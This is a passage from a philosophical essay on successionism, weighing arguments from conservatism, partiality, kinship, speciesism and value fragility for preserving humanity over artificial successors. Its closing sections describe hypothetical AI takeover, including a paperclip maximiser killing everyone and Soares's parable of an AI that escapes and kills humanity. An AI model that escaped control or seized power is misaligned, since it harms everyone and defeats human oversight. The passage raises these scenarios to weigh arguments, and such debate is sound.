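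Even that conclusion faces a difficulty, because humanity will end one day. Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, objected that Scheffler's view makes life resemble a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. If a generation's life has value only when the next generation's does, the last generation's life has none. Then the life of the generation before it has none either, and so on back to us.

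The objection fails if the dependence is only partial. Suppose each generation gets half the possible value of its life from what it does and enjoys, and the other half in proportion to the value of the next generation's life. With 1 as the maximum, the last generation has a value of 0.5. The one before it has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a generation with *k* more to come has

1 − 0.5^(*k*+1).

With ten generations to come, that is already above 0.999. On these assumptions, an extinction three centuries away would hardly affect the value of life today. This fits how people carry on even though they know the Sun will not last for ever. But the same calculation weakens any argument that appeals to our own lives to justify a very long human future, because if people wanted later generations only to give their own work a point, a few centuries would be nearly enough.

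### Four reasons to care about later generations

In his later book *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) gives further reasons for wanting "the chain of human generations" to continue, which he calls reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. People have an interest in the chain continuing because the value of many activities depends on there being later generations. Many people love humanity itself and would be distressed by its destruction, as they would be if someone they loved were in danger. They also value things that would disappear with humanity, such as singing, friendship and hilarious jokes. Finally, the generations depend on each other, since later people owe their existence to earlier people, whose lives get part of their value from those who come later.

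Greaves suspects that much of this describes people's feelings without justifying them. Someone who asks why they should worry about future generations is told that they love humanity, and can then ask why they should love it. She also finds something grotesque in wanting quadrillions of people to have the chance to live partly so that one's own life feels more worthwhile. Scheffler rejects that reading, and says that people have an interest in later generations partly because those generations already matter to them. Greaves replies that his reason of interest then adds nothing, because it either repeats that people love humanity or relies on the ordinary moral claim that future lives matter.

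Her objection still leaves Scheffler with a useful answer to people who call concern for humanity a selfish bias. A scientist who works on a vaccine for people she will never meet is not being selfish, even if her life would feel emptier without them. But he has not shown that an observer without the scientist's attachments would be making a mistake.

### Whether the next generation has to be human

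In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher uses Scheffler's thought experiments to argue that our lives gain meaning from the continued existence of human-like beings after our deaths, whether or not they belong to our species. Most defenders of humanity would resist this conclusion. Danaher infers from it that people have a reason to pursue projects that make a future with such beings more likely. He thinks artificial offspring could sustain that future better than human children, because they would be less vulnerable to disease and could survive long journeys between the stars.

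Danaher calls beings human-like if they think and perceive much as we do, share many of our values and would continue our science, art and moral projects. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. He thinks genes do not matter, because the people in the infertility case despair over the loss of future strangers as well as their own descendants.

Danaher supports his claim by repeating the asteroid test with a next generation that consists entirely of beings like Data, whom a disaster will destroy thirty days after your death. He thinks you would be about as distressed as in the original. But this distress would not show that they were a full substitute for human beings. Someone might be just as upset to learn that a disaster would kill all their friends' children, but they would not accept those children in exchange for their own.

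The infertility case is a fairer test. Suppose humans can have no more children, but beings like Data will keep the laboratories and orchestras going. If knowing this removed all the despair, people must have wanted only heirs to their projects. More likely, it would remove only some of the despair. A composer would be glad to have an audience, but many other people would still mourn the end of human life.

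Scheffler's four reasons fit this mixed reaction. Artificial successors could satisfy the reason of interest when they had a use for our work. A historian could write for them, but a cancer researcher could do little for beings who never get cancer. They could satisfy the reason of valuation if they really sang and made friends. Reciprocity could hold too, since they would owe their existence to us and we would depend on them for part of the point of our work. Only the reason of love clearly requires humanity to survive, because a substitute does not satisfy someone who loves a particular thing.

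Scheffler writes that people want the causal chain of generations to continue. Crocker (2021) doubts that the familiar kind of causal connection is what matters, and argues that people would still care, for Scheffler's reasons, if later generations came about in a very unfamiliar way. That seems right if machines grew human children from stored embryos after a thousand-year gap. The argument applies less clearly to beings who are not human.

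Danaher's argument gives little support to successionism. He says the artificial offspring he proposes should have abilities within or only slightly beyond the human range, because beings drastically different from us might not care about our projects. That excludes a superintelligence. He also allows for people to keep having human children alongside the artificial ones.

The advantages that Danaher gives his artificial offspring may also weaken the case that they would share our values. Scheffler thinks that many human values depend on our vulnerability, and Wallace worries that changing human limits too much might take the value out of activities such as art and sport. For example, finishing an ultramarathon would mean little to a runner who cannot get tired. Danaher replies that his offspring could still have accidents or run out of power. They would then have some use for courage, but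 probably not for end-of-life care.

### How much better a replacement would have to be

Cohen's bias was not absolute. Harry (2007) points out in *The Truth in Conservatism* that Cohen told readers of an early draft not to expect him to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations. A person can recognise a reason without being able to say how much it weighs, but the weight matters a great deal if someone proposes to replace humanity with minds whose lives are three times as good.

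In the earlier comparison, 10 billion humans have a total well-being of 10 billion, and the artificial minds that could replace them have 30 billion. If keeping humanity adds a one-time bonus of 100 billion, the artificial minds' advantage of 20 billion per generation matches the bonus after five generations and exceeds it after that. If the bonus instead doubles the value of human well-being in each generation, replacement is still better, by 30 billion to 20 billion. Tripling the value produces a tie, which a designer could break by making slightly happier minds.

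*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism (2021)* suggests that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as a source of final value. On this view, the Parthenon is worth more than a perfect copy because ancient Athenians built it. Humanity also has a history that no successor could repeat, so even a consequentialist could see something irreplaceable in it. But the value of that history would be only one part of the total value, and enough happiness elsewhere could outweigh it.

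Cohen's bias can be much weaker and still justify keeping humanity if humans and artificial minds can both exist. In the earlier example, keeping 100 million humans reduced the total by less than one per cent, and even a very weak bias would justify that loss. However, 100 million people whom artificial minds kept as a kind of exhibit might not preserve much of what is valuable about humanity, just as keeping a single fellow in a back room would not preserve All Souls.

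### Whether the argument would have blocked our own evolution

If our distant ancestors had been conservatives in Cohen's sense, they might have tried to prevent the changes that produced *Homo sapiens*. Most people are glad that nobody did. A successionist can say that we are now in our ancestors' position, and that our successors will be just as glad if we let them come into existence.

But we can be glad of a result even if there was reason to resist it. A man who was born only because his mother's first husband died can be glad to be alive and still think the death was a terrible loss. Humans also evolved through ordinary births, and no generation had to decide whether to replace itself with something else. A conservative can accept gradual change, because a thing can change a great deal and remain the same thing, as All Souls College has since 1438. This reply would also permit a change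 into something artificial, if it were gradual enough and each stage preserved enough of what came before.

Cohen's bias towards whatever exists creates a further problem. Nebel imagines that All Souls has admitted undergraduates and become a Christian rock record label. Cohen would surely want to reverse the changes, but his bias gives some reason to keep the record label. Likewise, if artificial minds had already replaced humanity, the bias would give some reason to keep them and no reason to bring humans back from frozen embryos.

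Scheffler's conservatism avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns valuable things that people actually value. Nebel explains that, on this view, people can be attached only to what they know, so they cannot yet value a replacement that does not exist. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also relies on attachment, and on the pain people feel when they lose what they are attached to. These accounts explain why people today should favour humanity over its possible successors. But on Quigley's account, this reason would weaken if people stopped caring about humanity, and a superintelligence might persuade them to stop without causing them any pain.

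### Whether a species can have this kind of value

Nebel's own proposal supports preserving valuable things out of concern for their good, provided that events can be good or bad for them. People clearly qualify, since each person can flourish or suffer. It is less clear whether humanity does, because the species has no experiences of its own. *‘Humanity’* observes that people often talk as if humanity were a corporate entity, independent of the individuals who belong to it. Things can go badly for a company even though it has no feelings, but perhaps only because they go badly for its owners, staff or customers.

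Wallace thinks that people love humanity as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings through its history, and not only as a biological group. Frick also includes cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children in what has final value, though he leaves open exactly what would count as humanity's survival. On this richer account, what is valuable about humanity would not survive in animals with human genes but no culture, or in machines that inherited the culture after the last human had died.

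Humanity is one of several things people value that need both a community and its practices. A village festival, for example, would end if the villagers forgot the dances, or if they all left and a touring company performed the dances instead, however well. This is a reply to a successionist who suspects that philosophers have combined biology and culture simply to exclude machines.

If humanity is valuable as a species with an irreplaceable history, other species must have some value of the same kind. That helps answer the charge of speciesism, because a person can apply one standard to humans, tigers and blue whales. But being a unique species with a long history cannot be enough, because the smallpox virus was one too, and hardly anyone regrets its eradication. Defenders of humanity therefore need to say which features make a species worth keeping, without describing them so generally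 that any sufficiently advanced mind would serve just as well.

Defenders of this argument also have to count the species that humans destroy. If each of those species is valuable in itself, human extinction might save more irreplaceable things than it destroyed. Defenders can reply that humanity contains far more of value than most species, including every language, religion and work of art, and that people could protect other species without dying out. Anyone who accepts this reply should also be ready to protect artificial minds once they have existed long enough to have a valuable history, though that would not be a reason to create them.

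## The argument from loyalty to one's children and one's kind

The parent who told Druggan "I would prefer my child to live" gave an agent-relative reason, one that holds for that parent because the child is theirs. The parent did not claim that the child was wiser than a superintelligence or that the world would be poorer without human beings. Arguing from such a reason to the survival of the species takes several steps, and some of them need premises beyond a parent's love.

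### From one child to everyone's children

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine that two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other, and you have time to save only one side. Normally you should save two people rather than one, but it seems permissible to save your brother. They call your reason for saving him a reason of partiality, because it comes from an attachment you value for its own sake. A parent can have the same kind of reason to save a child rather than some greater mind.

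The parent on X did not need partiality to object to killing. A rescuer on the pier faces a danger that already exists, whereas someone who builds a lethal superintelligence creates one. Strangers also have a reason not to kill the child, and an orphan has the same right to life as a child with devoted parents. The parent's tie adds a reason to refuse either to help with the project or to approve of it, however large the gain to the rest of the world.

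Parents' reasons to protect their own children can conflict, as when a lifeboat has one place left, but all parents have reason to oppose a danger to every child. Householders behind a sea wall all have reason to repair it, even if each cares only about their own house. Similarly, anyone who loves somebody has a reason to oppose a machine that would kill everyone, whether or not they care about humanity.

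This agreement breaks down when people face different risks. Suppose a girl has a 50 per cent chance of dying from an illness that a superintelligence would cure, but building one has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Building it would cut her chance of dying to 10 per cent. For a healthy boy whose chance of dying over the same years is 0.1 per cent, it would raise that chance to about 10 per cent. Both sets of parents act out of love, but they want opposite things. A rule against protecting one child by endangering all the others would favour the boy, but that rule is impartial and does not follow from the love the girl's parents have for her.

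This argument is harder to extend to the distant future, because the people whom somebody now loves will all have died in about a century anyway. One way to extend it is through what those people care about. If I love my daughter, I have some reason to care about whatever she cares about, including her future children, and she will have the same reason to care about theirs. But this depends on her wanting children. If her whole generation would rather not have any, I cannot want grandchildren for her sake. Concern for someone for another person's sake also weakens with each further relationship. A man may lend money to his wife's brother because she is fond of him, but he is unlikely to lend it to the brother's friend.

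Many people want humanity to continue long after everyone they know has died, as Scheffler's thought experiments suggest. But someone could love their child intensely without having that wish, so it is a separate attachment.

### How far kinship reaches

Genetic ties to descendants weaken with each generation, though they might seem to reach further than affection does. A parent passes on half of their DNA to each child, so a descendant *n* generations later carries on average (1/2)^*n* of an ancestor's DNA, if that ancestor appears only once in the descendant's family tree. The table shows this share and the number of descendants there would be if everyone in the line had two children.

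| Generation | Expected share in each descendant | Number of descendants | Total of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (children) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (grandchildren) | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1,024 | 1 |

Ten generations take roughly 300 years. If people cared about descendants in proportion to the expected share of their DNA each one carries, they would care 512 times as much about a child as about someone in the tenth generation. A defender of kinship can point to the last column, where the total does not shrink. But a person who cared about that total would care about copies of their DNA, and no parent would trade a daughter for a thousand frozen samples of it.

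The figures are also only averages. People inherit DNA in large blocks, so about half of the tenth generation would carry none of the ancestor's DNA. Counting similarity instead of descent does not help, because any two people share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA, so by that measure a stranger matters almost as much as one's own child.

Within several thousand years, anyone who still has descendants will probably be an ancestor of every human then alive. Two families who now quarrel over superintelligence will therefore have the same distant descendants, if their lines survive. This gives everyone with a surviving line a common stake in the far future, but by then kinship will no longer distinguish one person's descendants from another's, which was the reason for appealing to it.

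Adoption suggests that parents' reason to favor their child was never based on kinship. An adopted son's expected share is zero, yet his parents would still save him before two strangers. Their history of caring for him, which also mattered in the discussion of Hanson's descendants, explains most of this. But on the day they bring him home, before they have any history with him, they already have more reason to save him than the baby next door. By then they have taken on the role of his parents, and he depends on them.

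Basing the parent's reason on care and commitment makes it more secure for the living child but weaker for the distant future, because nobody has looked after the people of the year 3000 or taken on the role of their parents. A generation could commit itself to having successors, much as a couple on an adoption list prepare for a child they have not met. But it could also withdraw that commitment, as the couple could by leaving the list.

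If care and commitment are enough to justify loyalty to a child, an artificial child could qualify too. Suppose a couple bring one up for twenty years, and it worries about its exams, quarrels with them and later looks after them. If it can feel and things can go well or badly for it, they have the same kind of reason to save it as adoptive parents have to save theirs, and "I would prefer my child to live" would be a good answer to anyone who wanted to switch it off. This does not favour replacing humans, because parents with a human son and an artificial daughter have reason to protect both, and no reason to give up either to a superintelligence that a company has built and neither child has met.

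### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the species itself in *The Human Prejudice*. He began by rejecting the idea of a cosmic point of view from which humans have some definite importance. Without such a point of view, humans are neither cosmically important nor cosmically insignificant, and they can still be important to us. Williams thought that many people who stop believing humans are the centre of creation are muddled when they conclude that humans are insignificant, because they still assume there is a test of cosmic importance, which we have failed. People who give special consideration to humans need not think that humans matter more from any point of view but a human one.

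Williams used this argument against philosophers who say that self-awareness or rationality is morally relevant and being human is not. If those traits matter because we value them, then being human matters too, since we also value that. The alternative is that the world is simply better for containing them, which assumes the cosmic point of view that Williams rejects. Sutton asks us to look at succession from the standpoint of the universe, and this has the same problem, because the universe has no standpoint from which more intelligence is better or worse.

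Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's main critics, answers that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether or not they care, and that this requires no belief in a cosmic order. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies on Williams's behalf that if such reasons exist, humans might equally have one to care about humanity. That is possible, but Williams's defenders would then lose the advantage he claimed, because they would have to argue for that reason, as Savulescu would for his.

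The essay ends with a science fiction scenario in which aliens arrive who are reasonable, benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destabilising, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters calling on people to stand up for humanity. He compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. He thought their loyalty to the species would be nothing new, because we already rely on it whenever we help someone just because they are human. We have never had to spell it out, since no other creature on Earth can respond with a loyalty of its own.

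Williams then made the case harder by supposing that the aliens study our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. Collaborators who have agreed to judge everything by principles they share with the aliens might have to accept this and dismiss their own reluctance as one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, he wrote, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

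Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for attacking speciesism, replied, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find that removing humans was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. If it were, he said, people should reject the instinct to side with their species. Savulescu would let people resist out of self-interest, but he also wrote that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether morality supports the resisters.

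People who resist the aliens can defend themselves on moral grounds without appealing to loyalty. Someone who thinks that nobody may kill a rational being of any species can condemn the aliens' final plan, and someone who believes in self-government can object to their reforms. Williams's challenge is therefore a bigger problem for utilitarians than for people who believe in rights. The appeal to loyalty is needed only when nobody violates a right, as when aliens or artificial minds offer honest arguments for having no more children and leave everyone free to refuse. But Williams's question about which side we are on fits that case least, because nobody is attacking, and a person who finds the arguments convincing has not joined an enemy.

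It is also unclear who would be on our side. Savulescu imagined discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expected us not to mind very much, and inferred that species membership does not matter. Grau thinks we would go on regarding them as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is not about chromosomes. This is a good defence of Williams against the charge that his loyalty depends on an arbitrary fact of biology. But it implies that artificial minds who had lived among us long enough, as colleagues and in-laws, might belong to the "us" to whom he was loyal.

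### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, applies this kind of loyalty to AI in her essay "Why I am not a successionist". She grants that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity. She regards this preference as hardwired by biology. She does not expect others to prefer her family to their own, but she does expect them to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and to share her wish that the species continue.

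Panickssery would not mind if humans evolved into something else as gradually as apes evolved into humans, as long as each generation endorsed the next and no one was replaced at any particular moment. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become highly intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may well deserve the planet more than the chimpanzees did, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants.

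She might even accept a computer simulation in which her family and their descendants lived through their future evolution at enormous speed, provided it was faithful and everyone in it lived a life as real as ours. She is less sure about editing herself, one gene at a time, into her own remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on and endorse each step.

With these concessions, she cannot object to our descendants becoming any particular kind of being. A thousand small changes, each of which people welcomed, might produce a mind as unlike ours as any superintelligence. She can object only to a break in the line of generations, and her reason is that she values each generation for itself and not only for what it leads to. This is a good reason to oppose a project that kills people or prevents them from having the children they want, but a weaker one if the last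 generation is content to be the last, because no later generation would then exist for her to value.

One reader told Panickssery that he has an equally hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. His comparison shows that being hardwired doesn't justify an urge, but people can still examine both urges and keep only the love of their children, which most parents can act on without hurting anyone. The comparison is more troubling if preferring humans means leaving no room for other minds that can feel. Panickssery's preference would then harm those minds, and she would have to say how much harm it justifies.

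Nicholas Agar, who advised against creating beings with overwhelming claims on resources, offers a reason why people might be right to prefer human lives even to lives that seem better. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement, which *Thoughts about our species' future* (Agar, 2010) defines as changing people until their abilities and other traits far exceed what any human can have today. According to his species-relativism, members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for another. For example, hunting moths in the dark might be the best part of a contented bat's life but worth nothing to a person, so she could turn down that life without being mistaken about bats.

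Agar's view creates a difficulty for Shiller, whose argument compares human lives with artificial ones. If some of the goods in each kind of life count only for the species that has them, there may be no common scale for comparing the two. The difficulty is only partial, because Agar accepts that species can share some moral experiences, such as pain. Shiller relies heavily on illness, cruelty and frustration, which would probably be bad for artificial minds too.

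Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs Agar's argument from this view. Agar holds that people should promote or honour what they value, and that radical enhancement may create beings who are not human and whose lives may lack value for humans, so people should not pursue it. The blog objects that people could switch to the posthuman perspective, since someone who became posthuman would value posthuman things and have no regrets. Agar answers that the boundary between species is more likely to matter morally than the boundary between cultures, but he still has to show that a person loses something important by crossing it. His relativism also allows a superintelligence to reject our way of life for lacking value to it, just as it allows humans to reject a superintelligence's.

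Because the argument is about what enhancement "may" do, Agar supports it with a precautionary principle, under which people should avoid a policy with even a small chance of a very bad result. People can't apply such a principle until they specify which results are bad enough, how strong the evidence has to be and what they should do instead. Some ways of specifying these would support the opposite of what Agar wants. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu have argued that a small group may eventually be able to destroy humanity, and that improving people's moral character with technology may be the only way to stop them. Anyone who feared that enough would have a precautionary reason to enhance people.

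### The comparison with racism

Singer's case against speciesism rests on the principle that we should give equal weight to like interests. If a child and a pig would suffer equally from a burn, the two burns matter equally. The principle allows different treatment when needs differ, as when we give hay to a hungry horse but not to a hungry child. But it forbids counting a being's suffering for less because of its species, just as we must not count a person's suffering for less because of their race. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet 2025) reports that many animal ethicists think speciesism is wrong in the same way as racism and for the same reason. If they are right, an artificial mind that could suffer as we do would have the same claim on us as a human being, and a preference for our own kind would no more justify discounting its suffering than that of a neighbour of another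 race.

Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer has not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. As Hopster (2019) explains in *The Speciesism Debate*, in Kagan's view Singer has only intuition to support his claim that the line between beings that can feel and things that cannot matters morally. A speciesist can equally appeal to the intuition that it matters whether the being in pain is human.

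Hopster replies that a racist could claim that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. He adds that speciesist intuitions deserve less trust than some others because they benefit the people who have them, whether or not they are correct, and because psychologists have found that speciesist attitudes tend to go together with racism, sexism and homophobia. The first reply is strong because it shows that an appeal to intuition alone could also defend racism. The argument from self-interest is weaker. A parent's preference for their own child also serves the parent's genes, and few critics of speciesism want people to abandon it. Besides, discrediting an intuition undermines claims to knowledge. It may count against someone who says that human pain really is worse, but Panickssery states only a preference.

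Kagan doubts that most people are speciesists. In a lecture described on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he used the example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he is not human, and Kagan inferred that people favour persons, meaning roughly beings who are rational and aware of themselves over time. He calls his developed view modal personism, because it gives extra weight to some individuals who are not persons but could have been, such as a human being with severe brain damage from birth. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects that Kagan leaves out individuals who still have the potential to become persons, and says that including them would have implausible implications about abortion and the status of certain animals.

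Kagan's partial defence of ordinary attitudes explains why people may favour a child over a pig, but it doesn't justify siding with humans in a dispute with a conscious superintelligence. Such a superintelligence would be a person without being human, like Superman. Anyone who wants to justify preferring humans to artificial persons needs a better answer than Kagan's to the comparison with racism.

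*The Human Prejudice* identifies a difference between favouring human beings and racism or sexism. Racists and sexists who are challenged to justify themselves rarely say only "he's black" or "she's a woman". They make claims about intelligence or character, which are false and serve to keep them in power. "It's a human being", by contrast, seems to work as a reason without such claims. Savulescu replied that this is an accident of history, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. He is right that such a racist would be no better than one with a bad theory. Grau points out that Williams never claimed the difference proved him innocent of prejudice, and that it does show how deep our concern for human beings goes, though a deep concern can still be mistaken.

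Pugh and colleagues have a more promising answer. They hold that partiality is justified only if the attachment behind it is valuable. In their pier example, saying that you saved the one person because she belonged to your race would be no excuse. Humans, however, developed the abilities that make them persons through a history that they share with one another and with no other species. Racial groups did not develop those abilities separately, so the same history cannot support a preference for one of them.

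To see how much this justifies, they imagine a burning building with a benevolent alien in one room. If a permanently unconscious human is in the other, they think you must save the alien, because she is a person and the human is not. If the human is a person too, they think it plausible that you may choose the human. Partiality for humanity thus gives only a weak reason, which applies after people have met their duties to persons of every species. They also admit that the idea needs further defence. A weak reason may be enough, though, when deciding whom to create. Artificial minds that do not exist do not need rescuing, so people who prefer to have human children neglect no duty to rescue them. The case for partiality would weaken with time, because artificial minds that lived alongside humans for centuries would come to share a history with them.

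Williams observed that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. A small nation that insists on using its own language in its schools seems admirable, while an empire that imposes its language on others does not. Humans are dominant over pigs and today's AI systems but would be subordinate to a superintelligence. Loyalty to humanity can therefore seem like a bad excuse for factory farming but a good reason for caution about building something more powerful than ourselves.

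Racism also has victims, but a decision not to build artificial minds has none among the minds it prevents. A government that tried to stop a minority from having children would be acting in a racist way, but it would be wronging members of that minority who are already alive. A decision not to build the first artificial persons wrongs no such group. Once artificial persons exist, the comparison with racism applies in full, and loyalty to humanity would be no excuse for enslaving them.

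### What people may do for their own, and what they may decide for others

Pugh and colleagues rely on the claim that you are permitted to rescue your brother from the pier. They mention a duty to rescue him only as a stronger claim that someone might make. If loyalty to humanity is only permitted, people do no wrong by refusing to make way for successors, and Druggan does no wrong by feeling no such loyalty. He may put his own life second to a greater mind, but it does not follow that he may put other people's lives second.

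Parents clearly have a duty to favor their children, not just permission to do so. A father who let his daughter drown to save two strangers would have failed her, even though more people survived. He brought her into the world or adopted her, and she relied on him. A similar basis for a duty to the species is harder to find, since people do not choose to be human and cannot leave the species. Even if such a duty exists, it would have limits, as loyalty to a country does. Germans who helped Hitler's enemies were right to be disloyal to their government. If humanity were treating conscious machines with comparable cruelty, a person might be right to take the machines' side while still opposing any plan to replace us.

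A permission or duty to favor one's own children or kind does not give anyone authority over the rest of the world. A mother may pay for her son's piano lessons and not for a stranger's, but if she marks his exam, she may not raise his grade. People who decide whether to build a superintelligence are in the examiner's position, because their decision affects everyone. An AI executive may not risk other people's lives because he admires artificial minds. Parents who want to stop him likewise cannot simply cite their own children. They have to show that he is endangering people who have not agreed to it, an argument that would be just as good coming from someone without children.

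Loyalty to humanity does not justify banning things that endanger nobody. Suppose a couple want to raise an artificial child that is harmless and no cleverer than they are. That loyalty entitles their neighbours to have human children themselves, but not to forbid the couple's choice.

The sick girl's case is harder, because her parents lose something whichever way the decision goes. Giving every person a veto over dangerous projects would condemn her, while giving every person a veto over restrictions would leave the healthy boy unprotected. Her parents and his would need a way of deciding that both could accept as fair, even if it went against them. A vote might work for people who are alive, but the people of 2300 can't take part in it, and a living parent's love, where this argument began, barely extends to them.

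## Whether successors would carry on anything worth having

Loyalty to one's own kind gives people a reason to refuse even an excellent successor. Others don't object to such a successor in principle, but doubt that companies will actually build a superintelligence that deserves to replace humanity.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, takes this position in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), which begins with two stories. In the optimistic one, AIs are cleverer than people but still have recognisable hopes. They live beside humans for a while, then settle the galaxy and make art as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. Humans remain on Earth or gradually die out. In the pessimistic one, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips, without feeling anything or making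 any art. Alexander expects something between the two, and thinks whether it is a catastrophe or basically fine will depend on the details.

### The traits Alexander asks about

Consciousness matters most to him, and he thinks its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. If we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. But only a few of the useful ways of processing information may involve consciousness, in which case a successor could function without it. Faggella, too, thinks a worthy successor must be conscious.

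Alexander would be happier for humanity to give way to many distinct individuals than to a single mind. Millions of copies of a chatbot already run at once, but he is unsure whether a society of them would resemble a nation or a hive. One reason to care whether successors are distinct is that there must be somebody else to forgive, to surprise or to fall in love with. Another is that a pleasant afternoon had by a million identical copies may not be a million times as good as the same afternoon had by one, although someone who simply adds up happiness would say that it is.

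He also asks whether successors would carry on art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would be useful for almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximiser needs physics to build better machines. Others might not survive. People may make art partly to impress one another, and music may be a by-product of how human brains work, so an AI heavily optimised for one task could lack both. This loss seems less serious than the loss of consciousness, because a society whose members loved one another and did mathematics would still be worth having without music.

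Page and Altman both spoke of humans merging with machines, which would make these questions less urgent. Alexander doubts this will happen by default. He says people have never merged with their tools, although surgeons could implant guns in people's arms if anyone wanted that. This is too strong, because cochlear implants send signals directly into the auditory nerve, though they restore an ordinary ability rather than add a new one. His chess example is better. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking go the same way, a merged mind will soon be weaker than a purely artificial one.

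Even if AIs had all these traits, Alexander would still feel some resistance. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he bets that even Page would fight them. He does not think this is speciesism, just as it was not racist of Native Americans to resist being wiped out by English colonists. He adds that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. This last claim goes slightly too far, since the colonists' crimes did not make their poetry worthless. We would have reason to resist a successor that killed us, but its civilisation could still contain something good.

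Alexander concludes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. He can therefore support that work without first settling whether the future should be human.

### A future with one value missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, makes a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. He would welcome a civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine, but he thinks it will come about only if something wants it to.

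Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks a dislike of repetition. It works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time. Suppose the experience is an evening on which old friends meet, laugh and make up a quarrel. Everyone is kind and happy, but nobody ever makes a new friend or learns anything. He also describes a mind that values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but does not care whether it has really done so. Another of his examples is a machine making real discoveries that nobody enjoys, because it has no experiences.

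These examples may not persuade a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life good. A hedonist can count a trillion repetitions of a delightful evening as a trillion delightful evenings, and on the total view that might be an excellent future. Yudkowsky needs his readers to agree that novelty and truth matter too, and most people probably do.

The strength of his claim also depends on how many values are critical in this way. If a superintelligence has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping each critical value, it has about a 35 per cent chance of keeping all of them if there are ten (0.9^10), and about a 73 per cent chance if there are three (0.9^3). Yudkowsky himself names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important, and says that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those (*In Praise of Boredom*). The chances may also not be independent,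 since a machine that learned from human writing could pick up most of our values together, or learn to describe all of them without holding any.

Yudkowsky argues that trying new things is useful only up to a point, so an intelligent mind would not necessarily avoid endless repetition. Someone who wants the best dinner in town might try ten restaurants and then eat at the best one forever. People keep trying others because they get tired of the same food, which he thinks is a peculiarity of how we evolved. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, commenters on the post doubted that the search would stop so soon. One argued that a single goal can take over the universe only if one mind gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage. Otherwise many minds with different goals would compete, and the result might be far more complicated. But competition preserves only what helps the competitors,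 so it might produce endless new engines and strategies without anyone to enjoy them.

Another commenter, evidently Hanson, asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky replied that it looks like luck only because we judge evolution's results by the values evolution gave us. He thereby concedes that he is using a human standard, and a successionist might say that this makes him parochial after all. But anyone who hopes for a wonderful alien civilisation is also using a human standard, since a paperclip maximiser has no such hope. The successionist can avoid this difficulty only by being content with whatever happens, including the paperclips, or by arguing that intelligence itself leads to moral insight.

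### The charge of human chauvinism

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill us all. On the book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that the welfare of any mind matters, even one that runs on transistors and wants nothing we want. They think that humanity should build superintelligence some day, and that a future locked into twenty-first-century values would be dystopian.

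They object to building it soon partly because killing everyone who stands in the way of a grand vision is how villains behave. They also expect the result to disappoint the people who hope for it. Most possible minds would not want a universe full of different kinds of beings, so a person who wants one cannot give absolute power to just any mind, because it might use that power to stop all the other kinds from existing. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everything may be destroyed by people who tolerate nothing.

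Soares illustrates the point with a parable in which engineers reassure one another that an AI's goals will at least be complex. The AI escapes, kills humanity and several young alien civilisations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two of the puppets' speeches are alike, but nobody is watching them.

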